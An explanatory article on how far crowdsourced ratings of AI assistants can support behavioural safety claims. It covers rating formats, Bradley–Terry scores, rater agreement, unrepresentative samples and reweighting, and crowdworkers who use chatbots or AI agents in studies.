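# How valid are crowdsourced human evaluations of interactive AI assistants?

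## How crowds evaluate AI assistants and what a safety claim requires

A crowdsourced evaluation of an AI assistant is a study in which many ordinary people talk with the assistant, or read what it wrote to others, and rate it. Most raters are crowdworkers, whom researchers recruit through online platforms such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk and pay per task. Some developers instead collect votes from visitors to a public website. The method became common in chatbot research because automatic scores matched human judgement poorly. Companies and academics now use the results to rank assistants, to choose between versions of a model, and sometimes to support claims about safety.

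The last use, supporting a behavioural safety claim, is the hardest. Such a claim is a statement about how often, for whom and in what conditions an assistant behaves harmfully. Whether crowd ratings can support it depends on how researchers run the study, from recruiting participants to publishing the result.

### From recruitment to a published claim

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe an evaluation called HUMAINE in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. All three work at Prolific, the platform that supplied the participants. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, paid them £9 an hour, and balanced the sample across 22 groups by country, age, ethnicity and political affiliation.

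In HUMAINE, each participant chose a topic and discussed it with two anonymised models side by side, sending every message to both at once. A turn is one user message together with the assistant's reply, and a session is one continuous conversation between a participant and an assistant. Conversations had to last at least three turns, and the median was six. Another language model monitored the conversations for one-word or copy-pasted messages, and the researchers removed participants who received three warnings (less than 1.6% of the sample).

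Participants then answered five questions, on task performance, communication style, fluidity, "Trust, Ethics & Safety" and the overall winner, picking a model or a tie for each. Petrova and colleagues used a statistical model to turn these choices into a score for each assistant. They also reweighted the demographic groups to match census figures (post-stratification) and published the scores on a public leaderboard. Their headline result was that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, since superseded, ranked first among 28 models, with a 95.6% probability of being the best.

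An assistant's rank is several steps removed from the conversations it is based on. Someone who spent six turns planning a holiday rated the assistant by pressing a few buttons, and a statistical model combined those ratings with thousands of others from conversations about homework, recipes and politics. The researchers could have made different choices at every step, and how they collect ratings affects the results more than one might expect.

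### Rating formats

Raters can judge each reply as it arrives or the whole conversation at the end. They can score one model alone or choose the better of two. In an interactive evaluation, raters talk with the assistant themselves. In third-party rating, they only read a transcript of someone else's conversation. HUMAINE raters talk with two models and choose between them based on the whole conversation.

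Pairwise comparison is practical because people can choose the better of two answers without a grading scale. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who built Chatbot Arena, the best-known public voting site, wanted votes from tens of thousands of strangers and saw no way to hold them all to one scale.

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) directly compared five evaluation formats in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*. The work predates ChatGPT and used variants of Facebook's BlenderBot, which were far weaker than any current assistant, so its numbers are of historical interest only. Crowdworkers played a character described in two sentences, opened with "Hi!", and chatted for six messages a side. The study compared the full BlenderBot model with three others: the same model without its minimum reply length, a much smaller version, and a version without training on dialogue.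 Smith and colleagues expected the full model to be better in every case, and judged each format by how often that model came out ahead. The table shows the results when raters were asked which model they would prefer for a long conversation.

| Format | Against shorter replies | Against smaller model | Against no dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, each turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Pairwise, whole conversation, read by outsiders | 77% | 56% | 70% |
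| As above, but each model talks to itself | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| One model, each turn | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| One model, whole conversation | 58% | 60% | 71% |

No format was best at detecting every difference between models. Outsiders who read two full transcripts side by side easily noticed that one model wrote longer replies, which people who scored one model at a time mostly missed. Participants in mid-conversation were best at noticing that the model without dialogue training often wrote replies that made little sense in context. When asked which speaker sounded more human, participants using the pairwise per-turn format favored the full model 93% of the time, while outsiders reading human chats favored it 54% of the time, which is close to chance. Part of that gap comes from the counting, because the 93% is the share of conversations in which the full model won more turns than its rival.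 It won 84% of single turns, which is still far from 54% for the same question about the same two models.

Smith and colleagues also noticed that ratings of single models varied with the day they were collected, perhaps because different workers were online. Late replies predicted the final score better than early ones, a sign of recency bias. If safety ratings have the same bias, a dangerous answer in the second turn may have little effect on a score given after the sixth.

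An obvious objection to the test is that one can judge whether a format "succeeded" only by already knowing which model was better. In *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup*, Liu, Lange and colleagues dropped that assumption and fixed their sample sizes in advance. In conversations of at least ten turns with four models based on GPT-2, they found that ratings of one model at a time were the worst at telling models apart. They also found only moderate agreement between participants and outside experts who rated the same conversations. The weakness of single-model rating is a problem for safety work, because the natural way to estimate how often an assistant does harm is to count the harms from that assistant alone.

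### From choices to scores

Leaderboards turn pairwise choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. It gives each assistant *i* a positive strength γ, and sets the probability that a rater prefers *i* to *j* at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}$$

Software then searches for the strengths that best fit all the recorded choices. For example, raters might prefer assistant A to B in 75 of 100 comparisons, and B to C in 60 of 100. If C's strength is set to 1, B's must be 1.5, since 1.5/2.5 is 0.6, and A's must be 4.5, since 4.5/6 is 0.75. By the same formula, A should beat C in 4.5/5.5 of cases, or about 82%, even though nobody compared that pair. Leaderboards typically show rescaled logarithms of the strengths, which here are about 1.50, 0.41 and 0 before rescaling. HUMAINE uses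 an extended version that allows for ties and for differences between demographic groups.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that the Bradley–Terry formula fails when preferences run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, because no set of strengths can reproduce them. The formula also assumes that the comparisons are a fair sample, an assumption that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines for Chatbot Arena.

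The more serious limit for safety is that Bradley–Terry predictions depend only on the ratios between strengths. Multiplying all three strengths by ten leaves every prediction unchanged. Fang and colleagues make the same point about the logarithms of the strengths, which the data determine only up to an added constant. The scores of A, B and C could therefore stay the same whether all three give dangerous advice in one conversation in ten or in one in ten thousand. Chatbot Arena does let voters choose "both are bad", but a Bradley–Terry score cannot record that judgment.

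### Reliability and validity

Researchers often defend their ratings by showing that raters agreed. Agreement is evidence of reliability, the degree to which repeated measurements or different raters give the same answer. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a measurement, and a measurement can be reliable without supporting that conclusion at all.

For a demonstration in *Common Law Annotations*, Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) formed six pairs of researchers, each standing in for a separate research group. Every pair scored single chatbot replies from one to five for appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness, using definitions deliberately kept to one line. Each pair scored fifty replies, discussed its disagreements on a recorded call, agreed on rules for the hard cases and scored again. The target was an average of 0.7 on Cohen's kappa,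 a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

Two of the pairs could rescore the same replies until they agreed, and both reached the target. The other four had to move on to fresh replies after each discussion, and none reached it. The two successful pairs had never spoken to each other, and on all three qualities, members of each pair agreed more with their partner than with the other pair. One pair had come to read "information content" as how specific a reply was, while the other judged it by the reply's length and whether its facts were right. The two pairs agreed most on appropriateness, which both had come to judge by whether the reply made sense.

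Lee and colleagues then gave the guidelines to Mechanical Turk workers, admitting only those who matched the researchers at 0.7 on a trial batch. On the full task, the workers agreed with each other less than the researchers had. For information content, kappa was 0.09 among workers who followed the first pair's rules and 0.20 among those who followed the second pair's. For appropriateness, the figures were 0.37 and 0.58.

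These raters read isolated replies and did not chat with an assistant, so the exact figures are weak evidence about interactive evaluation, but the same mechanism should apply there. A team studying harmful advice could train its raters to flag wrong medicine doses and ignore flattery of a user's delusions. It could then report an excellent kappa while missing much of what the public means by harm. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes the general point that several indicators may agree because they share a bias. Their agreement supports validity only when there is also an explanation of why they measure the intended property.

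### Four questions of validity

Social scientists commonly divide validity into four questions, following a 2002 textbook by Shadish, Cook and Campbell. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts these questions to trials that measure how access to AI affects people. With small changes, the four questions also fit crowd evaluations.

Construct validity is the extent to which an evaluation measures what it is meant to measure. HUMAINE's "Trust, Ethics & Safety" question combines reliability, transparency, ethical conduct and safety into a single choice. Participants declared a tie on this question 65% of the time, compared with 10% for the overall winner. The models may have been equally trustworthy, chats about topics such as recipes may not have tested their ethics, or participants may have been unable to tell the difference. The ratings don't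 show which explanation is correct.

Internal validity is the degree to which a study supports a claim about cause. If a developer reports that harmful replies fell after an update, the fall may have another cause, such as a different set of workers taking part the second time or the company changing the model again halfway through. Smith and colleagues ran all their single-model ratings at the same time for this reason. The problem matters less when a developer reports a single rate without claiming a cause, but it matters whenever someone compares two rates.

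Sound statistical inference requires enough data and proper treatment of it. Liu and colleagues calculated that a pairwise test in which raters must pick one reply needs only 196 turns to detect a ten-point gap in win rates 80% of the time. But a safety claim may depend on a failure rate of 0.5%, and a study just large enough to detect a ten-point gap is of little use for measuring a rate that low. Turns from one conversation also resemble each other, so six turns from one person carry less information than one turn from each of six people.

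External validity is whether results carry over to other people, settings and versions of the system. *Principles and Guidelines* lists convenience samples, short artificial tasks and fast-changing models among the threats to it, and a typical crowd study has all three. Strength in one kind of validity does not make up for weakness in another. For example, *Principles and Guidelines* describes a well-identified effect on a badly chosen outcome as "a credible answer to the wrong question".

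### What a safety claim adds

A preference ranking may still identify the better assistant when participants are somewhat unrepresentative and miss some errors, provided these problems affect all assistants alike. A safety claim can be wrong even under that condition, because it states an absolute failure rate, and every missed failure lowers the estimate.

An update can also make an assistant safer without affecting which replies users prefer. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an update that lets ChatGPT carry short safety notes from one conversation into later ones. In internal tests built from high-risk cases spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes.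 OpenAI hoped for this result because it was checking that the update did not harm ordinary use, but a preference vote on everyday chats would have scored the two versions as equal.

The events that matter most for safety are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. A random sample of a thousand users would include one or two people in the second group over a whole week. If each of the thousand did a single paid session, quite likely none of the sessions would include such a conversation, so the study would not test how the assistant handles one. In real use, though, even rare events happen often. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for conversations with the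 potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions, estimates that severe cases of each kind occur in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. A chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort a user's grasp of reality.

Rates also depend heavily on who is talking and about what. *Who's in Charge?* finds moderate or severe potential for such distortion in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those on software development. How users express themselves matters too. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) tests six models against standards from support workers. Two Claude models met the standards in 68–97% of conversations where the user expressed distress in concentrated form, and in 59–87% where the user scattered it through ordinary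 talk. A failure rate therefore means little without a description of the users and their conversations.

In a hypothetical case, a developer pays for 1,000 crowd sessions with its assistant, and no participant reports any harmful advice. The developer then announces that fewer than 1 in 200 conversations with the assistant contain harmful advice.

The evidence gives the announcement some support. If the sessions were independent and participants reported every harmful one, the probability of receiving no reports at a true rate of 1 in 200 would be only about 0.0067, a figure that *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives for the same numbers. But the claim is broader than the evidence. It covers all harmful advice, including any that participants didn't notice and so didn't report. Readers will also take "conversations" to mean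 those of the assistant's real users, although the evidence comes from crowd sessions.

*Principles and Guidelines* suggests that such sentences should name the population, task, system and period, and mark anything beyond them as needing more evidence. The developer could then write that 1,000 paid workers reported no harmful advice in one session each with one version of the assistant, on stated topics and in a stated month.

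## Who the participants are and whom they leave out

A safety claim that gives its population as "paid workers" is useful only to readers who know who those workers are. They are adults, mostly from a few countries, who have signed up to answer questions for money, and many already use chatbots every week. This undermines the claim if the people left out would have had different conversations or judged them differently.

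### The people on the platforms

Among the 155 respondents to the survey in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), the most widely used crowdsourcing platforms were Prolific (53%) and Mechanical Turk (47%). Amazon then permanently closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026, according to the site's notice, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Researchers can therefore no longer sample the worker pool behind older Mechanical Turk findings, such as those of Lee and colleagues on rating guidelines.

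Prolific's pool is large but concentrated in a few countries. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, report 101,954 active members in the United States, 53,504 in the United Kingdom and 12,785 in Canada. Prolific advertises 200,000 active participants across more than 38 countries on its product page, *Build products using the best possible research data*. If both counts define "active" the same way, about five in six participants live in those three countries. According to the page, Prolific offers representative samples only for the United States and the United Kingdom.

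People also have to find the platform. Lumsden, a data analyst at Prolific, wrote in an old post, *Prolific's participant pool*, that all 170,000 people with accounts at the time had heard of it by word of mouth. Prolific had never advertised, but it paid members for referring friends, and money-saving websites recommended it. A panel that grows this way will attract people who look for small online earnings. It's unclear how far this recruitment pattern still holds.

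Researchers then filter the pool for experience. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) admitted only Prolific members with at least 100 completed studies and a 95% approval rate, and *Motivated Reasoning and Blame* (2020) required more than 1,000 completed tasks on Mechanical Turk. Sehgal and colleagues obtained the study histories of 408 Prolific workers and found 712,930 usable records over about three years, an average of roughly 1,750 each. The typical worker has done fewer, because the busiest account for much of the total and the researchers sought experienced members, but first-time participants are still rare in this kind of data.

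Many participants also use chatbots regularly. Of 500 Prolific workers whom Sehgal and colleagues surveyed in September 2026, 63% used ChatGPT at least weekly and 32% at least daily. Among US adults, 44% ever use ChatGPT and 24% use any chatbot daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Most of the Prolific respondents lived in Britain. DSIT, the British government's science department, found that 59% of adults there had used some form of generative AI in the previous three months, a much looser measure than weekly use of ChatGPT.

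This bias can partly help when the claim is about an assistant's users. People who never use chatbots aren't among them, so a panel of regular users may resemble the user base better than a cross-section of the country would. The panel represents beginners less well, and they may not yet know that a fluent answer can be wrong.

### Differences between groups in HUMAINE

HUMAINE, the 28-model comparison by Petrova and colleagues, shows how much the mix of people can change a result. Its participants typically spent about 15 minutes on the task. They came from 22 overlapping groups, six defined by country and age, eight by country and ethnicity, and eight by country and political affiliation. One person could therefore qualify for three groups, and could take part and be paid once for each.

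Petrova and colleagues compared each model's rank within a group with its rank overall. The average difference was 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for instance, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the United States and tenth in the United Kingdom. Older participants also declared a tie for overall winner more often than the youngest group did (12.5% against 9.7%).

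Some of this movement must be chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But the groups were similar in size, so chance should have moved the ranks about equally on all three traits. The extra movement across ages is therefore probably real. A site that lets anyone vote and doesn't record age cannot detect it.

These are differences in general preference. HUMAINE is much less informative about safety, where 65% of comparisons ended in a tie. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have become about equally safe, but they lean towards the explanation that open-ended chat doesn't reliably bring up ethical or safety problems. They therefore recommend separate studies built around sensitive topics and high-stakes advice.

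The transcripts give that reading some support. A language model that sorted the conversations classed 71.5% as information seeking and only 10.5% as personal advice. But health was the most common subject, at 12.9%, so a fair number of participants discussed something where a bad answer could hurt them. The researchers work at Prolific, which would gain from demand for more specialised studies. Still, a 65% tie rate reflects poorly on their own method, and they had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

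### Disagreement about safety

To find out whether groups disagree about safety itself, researchers have to show them the same conversations. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) did this in *DICES Dataset*, using 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They recruited 123 people in the United States, spread across age and ethnic groups, and had each of them rate all 350. They later dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with three to five in most projects.

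Raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single "yes" counted as an unsafe rating. About 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. Agreement varied between ethnic groups. Latino raters agreed most on a standard reliability measure, but white raters agreed most when measured by the share choosing the most popular answer.

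The larger gap was between the crowd and Google's safety experts. The raters' majority label differed from the expert label on 34% of conversations. In 30%, the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and the reverse happened in only 4%. The experts also write the company's rating guidelines, so their label partly reflects company policy. But if the experts were right, a large and deliberately diverse crowd labeled about 105 of the 350 conversations safe when they were unsafe. Majority voting also hides minority views, since a reply that 40 of the 104 raters find dangerous is still labeled "safe".

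Unlike the DICES raters, who read conversations, participants in the PRISM project rated their own live conversations. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 adults on Prolific, born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models at the end of 2023. Participants could talk about anything, about their values, or about something controversial in their community. For the United Kingdom and the United States, the researchers used samples matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate country studies with quotas, because Prolific's members outside those two countries were mostly in Europe and North America.

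PRISM added evidence that people of different backgrounds start somewhat different conversations, although every topic drew a mix of people. An unrepresentative sample can therefore distort both what the assistant is asked and how its replies are judged. PRISM can't separate these two effects because no two participants rated the same conversation. If one group reports more unsafe answers, its members may be stricter, or they may have asked riskier questions.

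Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their sample still skews white, Western and educated, and includes only English speakers. *PLURAL* (2026), a newer multi-country dataset, criticises PRISM for the same Western skew and for having too few people to train country-specific models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes another successor, in which 66% of comparisons are in languages other than English and at least ten people responded to each of 2,582 prompts. Researchers can therefore compare how different people respond to the same prompt, though the dataset records which reply people prefer and is only indirectly about safety.

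In the broadest test so far, *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) examined whether a rater's cultural zone, such as Latin America or Orthodox Europe, helped to predict safety ratings after controlling for age, gender and (where recorded) ethnicity. Among 1,062 candidate records, they found only eight safety datasets with both demographic details and some indication of where raters came from. Cultural zone helped to predict ratings in six of the eight, including PRISM and a second DICES set with raters in the United States and India.

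On average, demographics accounted for only about 5% of the variation between raters, and cultural zone accounted for about the same when tested alone. Most of the variation is within these groups, so a study can match the census on age and ethnicity and still recruit unusually tolerant people.

Small average effects can still matter for particular conversations. Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four quadrants, according to whether their people lean towards traditional or secular values and towards survival or self-expression. They called an item culturally sensitive if probably only one quadrant would find it unsafe. If *k* of *n* raters in a quadrant mark an item as unsafe, their model describes the quadrant's underlying unsafe rate θ by

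$$\theta \sim \text{Beta}(1+k,\; 1+n-k)$$

and calculates *H*, the probability that θ is above one half. The item's score for a quadrant is that quadrant's *H* multiplied by (1 − *H*) for each of the others. In one example, an angry comment about the Catholic Church, none of 8 raters in the secular, self-expressive quadrant found the text harmful, while all 5 in the traditional, self-expressive quadrant did. The values of *H* are 0.002 and 0.984, so the score is about 0.98.

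Roughly 10% of items scored above 0.5, the threshold for counting as sensitive. Among the DICES conversations, the only chatbot conversations in this part of the analysis, 13.1% did. A safety team with no raters from the relevant quadrant would have labelled the sensitive items safe.

The 10% figure is probably too high, however, because the method accepts quadrants with as few as three raters. If two of the three call an item unsafe, *H* is already 0.69, and when the other quadrants are firmly on the safe side, one person's vote can make the item count as sensitive. When Saakyan and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.7, which excludes such cases, the share fell to about 3%. Even 3% is high compared with the failure rates that developers would like to claim.

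Dividing raters into narrower groups worsens the shortage of data. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) shows an AI-generated image of "a person with schizophrenia" that young South Asian men scored as mostly not harmful and young Black men scored as completely harmful. Another image in the same set had only 25 raters, so a group defined by ethnicity, generation and gender may contain one or two people, too few to tell the group's view from an individual's.

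### What reweighting can repair

Post-stratification can correct for groups that are too small in the sample. If group *g* makes up a share *W* of the target population and has a failure rate *p* in the study, the corrected rate is

$$\hat{p} = \sum_g W_g\, p_g$$

For example, take a developer whose users are 80% under 55 and who runs 1,000 crowd sessions with the following invented results.

| Age of participant | Share of users | Sessions | Harmful sessions | Failure rate |
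|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 55 | 80% | 950 | 19 | 2% |
| 55 and over | 20% | 50 | 4 | 8% |

The raw rate is 23 in 1,000, or 2.3%. The corrected rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 8%, or 3.2%. The raw rate was too low because the people who had trouble most often were underrepresented in the sample.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because half of it comes from just four harmful sessions among the older participants. If there had been two such sessions, the corrected rate would have been 2.4%, and with six it would have been 4.0%.

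HUMAINE applies the same idea to scores for AI models. Its statistical model estimates how each age, ethnic and political group differs from the average and weights those differences by census shares. It adds the three effects together and leaves out interactions between them. Petrova and colleagues tested this simplification on tie rates and found that particular combinations of traits explained between 7% and 50% of the variation. They kept the simpler model partly because some combinations had so little data. Black supporters of Reform UK, for instance, contributed 26 observations.

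Weighting participants to match a census is also wrong for claims about users. Pew Research Center finds that 66% of Americans under 30 use chatbots but only 23% of those aged 65 and over, so census weights give older people much more influence than their share of real conversations. A developer would do better to weight by its own usage records, but it would still have to assume that the older people in the panel resemble the older people who use the product. Only 6% of Americans over 65 say they are very or extremely confident with chatbots, and people of that age who complete online studies for money are likely to be among them.

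All of this presupposes that the sample contains at least a few members of every group. Suppose that 98% of an assistant's users have a failure rate of 0.1%, and that the study never reaches the other 2%, whose rate is 5%. The true rate is

$$0.98 \times 0.001 + 0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.00198$$

or about 0.2%. The study would report 0.1%, half the true figure, however many people it recruited. Among 100,000 users with one conversation each, 98 failures would occur in the large group and 100 in the small one. Half of all the harm would fall on people whom the study never met.

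Weighting cannot fix this, because the missing group's failure rate is unknown. A developer can still calculate the range of possible overall rates. If the assistant never failed the missing 2%, the overall rate would be 0.098%, and if it always failed them, the rate would be 2.098%. To support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 200 conversations, the developer would need outside evidence that the missing group's rate is below about 20%, which may be easy to show. A claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000 would require a rate below 0.1% in a group the developer knows nothing about.

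People in a mental health crisis belong to every age and ethnic group, so a sample can include almost none of them and still match the census in every row of a demographic table. Readers of the table may therefore not notice the gap.

### Minors and people in crisis

Both HUMAINE and PRISM recruited only adults, but many users are younger. Ipsos' *How deep is the UK's generative AI divide?* (2026) reports that nearly six in ten Britons aged 15 to 17 use ChatGPT, about the same as among those aged 18 to 24. The regulator Ofcom, whose research Turner summarises, found that half of online children aged 8 to 17 say they use AI tools. A rate from an adult panel doesn't cover these younger users, and there's little reason to assume it applies to them. Even young adults use chatbots differently from older adults. In the Pew survey, 20% of Americans under 30 had sought emotional support or advice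 from one, compared with 2% of those over 65.

Adults who go through a crisis can join a panel, but few will be taking part in a study at the time. At the rate OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT's users, about 35 of HUMAINE's 23,404 participants would have had a conversation about suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Each participant talked only briefly, on a topic of their choice, in a paid study that recorded every word, so it is unlikely that more than one or two raised the subject.

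Researchers have good reasons not to recruit these people on a crowdwork platform. A child can't give informed consent alone, and consent from someone in acute distress is doubtful. Measuring how often an assistant mishandles suicidal users would mean exposing suicidal people to that risk. Panels usually identify members by a code instead of a name, so nobody could easily send help. A researcher who stepped in at the first warning sign would protect the participant but cut short the conversation the study was meant to observe.

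Testing only adults in ordinary circumstances is justified, but it limits what a developer can claim. Even the headline must say that the rate applies to adults in ordinary circumstances, especially if teenagers use the product as often as young adults do.

### When a convenience sample is enough

Researchers who rely on online panels can reasonably reply that the group shares in the post-stratification formula don't affect the result if every group has the same failure rate. A convenience sample, made up of whoever was easy to recruit, is then as good as a perfect cross-section. If the failure rate had been 2% in both age groups in the example, any mixture of old and young would have produced 2%.

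Online convenience samples have a decent record in social science. *Motivated Reasoning and Blame* cites several comparisons in which they gave results much like those of representative samples. But these comparisons mostly measured the effect of a change, such as rewording a news story. *The Experimenters' Dilemma* (2021) describes an earlier study by Snowberg and Yariv, in which people recruited online cooperated more than students did in a prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by betraying the other. Across many other behaviours, the populations responded to changed conditions in comparable ways. *The Experimenters' Dilemma* found a similar gap in cooperation.

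A convenience sample is therefore more reliable for comparing two versions of an assistant than for estimating how often one fails. If an update halves the failure rate in every group, a sample should show that halving whatever mix of groups it contains.

Researchers can test whether failure rates are similar across people by repeating the study on a different population. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020), for example, compared Mechanical Turk workers with a demographically matched US sample of 164. The two samples ranked the proposed rights in much the same order, with correlations of 0.86 at the start of the study and 0.66 at the end. A safety study would need a stricter test, because a rank correlation can be 1 even when one group scores everything far lower than the other.

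Within a single study, researchers can compare the groups most likely to differ: newcomers and veterans of the panel, daily chatbot users and beginners, people who ask for personal advice and people who ask for recipes. If everyone also rates the same set of transcripts, as in DICES, researchers can tell whether a difference comes from the groups' judgement or from their conversations. However, failures are rare. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, a group with 1,000 sessions has one failure on average, so finding "no significant difference" between two such groups is very little evidence that their failure rates are similar.

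Large differences are easier to detect, provided researchers can reach the people their sample leaves out. If the missing 2% in the earlier example had a failure rate of 5%, the chance of seeing no failures in 60 independent sessions with them would be 0.95^60, or under 5%. Those 60 sessions would reveal more about the gap than another 60,000 with everyone else. Sessions with minors or people in crisis would need clinicians or other safeguards at hand, which an ordinary crowdwork platform doesn't provide.

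## Participants who use AI, and AI agents posing as participants

Comparing groups of participants is informative only if the participants wrote the messages and chose the ratings themselves. Some crowdworkers instead paste questions into a chatbot and submit its answers, and AI agents can now complete a whole study in a web browser. Published estimates of how often this happens range from almost none to more than 80% of participants. Much of this variation arises because researchers counted different things, on different platforms, in tasks where using AI was more or less tempting.

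### Assistance, delegation and autonomous accounts

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish three easily confused cases. With assistance, a person takes part in the study and uses a chatbot to help with some of the answers. With delegation, a person gives software the link to a study and lets it finish alone. With an autonomous account, software maintains its own identity on the platform and completes studies without human involvement. Delegation and autonomous accounts both produce AI agent participants, meaning software that completes a study on its own while posing as a person.

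Participants who use AI and AI agents posing as participants call for different defences. An identity check may stop software from opening an account, but it doesn't stop a verified person from handing the task to AI. Handing over a whole session also does more damage than asking a chatbot to tidy grammar, because the responses no longer reflect the participant's opinion.

In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) treat assistance and delegation as a continuum with no clear cut-off. They also describe spillover, in which people behave differently because they expect AI to be present, even when it isn't. For example, a player in a cooperation game may cooperate less if they suspect the other player is a bot. This form of spillover hardly applies to an assistant evaluation, where everyone knows the partner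 is an AI. But Rilla and colleagues also expect people to find AI use more acceptable as it spreads, and participants who are asked to chat with one chatbot may think it especially harmless to consult another.

### How often people get help

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an influential early estimate of AI use on Mechanical Turk in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. In June 2023, they paid workers a dollar to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words. They trained a classifier on summaries that people had written before ChatGPT existed and on others that they had generated with ChatGPT, then ran it on 46 new summaries by 44 workers. The classifier gave 21 of the 46 (46%) a probability above 50% of being AI-generated, and 15 (33%) a probability above 98%.

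Keystroke records showed that workers had typed five summaries without pasting, and the classifier labelled all five as human, which gives it some support. But the often-quoted range of 33 to 46% reflects only the choice of cut-off. With sampling error included, the estimates run from 20% to 61%.

A follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), tested the same kind of task on Prolific. Its classifier estimated AI use at 33–35% among 161 workers. In a second experiment with 720 workers, the rate was 27.6% among those not discouraged from using AI. One of the researchers, Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific, and another, David Rothschild, used to advise it.

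Both teams chose summarisation because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, so their estimates apply to tasks where the temptation to use AI is strong. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a study closer to an ordinary survey, with about five minutes of questions on drones and privacy. They flagged anyone who both copied survey text and pasted in outside text, anyone who pasted into every open question, and anyone who admitted to using AI. They flagged 4 of 50 participants on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (84%). About 40% of the Mechanical Turk group also had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some of them were working together. Mechanical Turk is now closed, but its former workers may well have moved to other platforms.

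All these methods infer AI use from its traces, but Sehgal and colleagues examined chatbot conversations directly. They obtained the study histories of 408 workers who used ChatGPT every week and had already donated their chats to an earlier study. By matching times, they found that workers had sent ChatGPT at least one message during 12,564 of 712,930 submissions. They then used another language model to check whether ChatGPT had supplied anything that could answer the study's questions. By this measure, it had done so in 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% of the total (95% interval 0.72–1.32%), but 68% of the workers had received such help at least once.

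Both figures can be true because experienced workers complete so many studies. If a worker gets help at random on a share *p* of submissions, the probability of at least one assisted submission among *n* is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If a worker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using AI on each submission, the chance of using it at least once over about 1,750 submissions, the group's average, is 83%. Regular use was much rarer. 13.5% of the workers used AI on 2% or more of their submissions, and 21 people, about 5% of the group, produced 64% of all assisted submissions, an average of more than 200 each. Without those 21, the overall rate of assisted submissions would have been 0.40%.

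Workers who got help usually used it for only part of a study. Two-fifths of the assisted submissions involved a single exchange with ChatGPT. In the rest, the time between the first and last message was typically 29% of the time spent on the study.

Choosing weekly ChatGPT users probably raised the study's estimate, while leaving out other chatbots lowered it, since 76.5% of these workers used another AI service more than once a month. Participants had also agreed twice to share private records. Of the 767 who had donated chats, 425 sent their submission histories, and those who declined may have had more to hide. They had used ChatGPT about as much as the others, but that doesn't show whether they had used it on studies. The researchers could see what ChatGPT wrote but not what workers submitted, and the records end in February 2026.

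None of this seems likely to raise the estimate from 1% to 30%. Even if workers had received help from other chatbots three times as often as from ChatGPT, the total would be at most 4%. The two estimates are compatible because the high one comes from a single task on which using AI was tempting, while the low one is an average over more than 127,000 studies, many of which presumably gave people little reason to ask for help.

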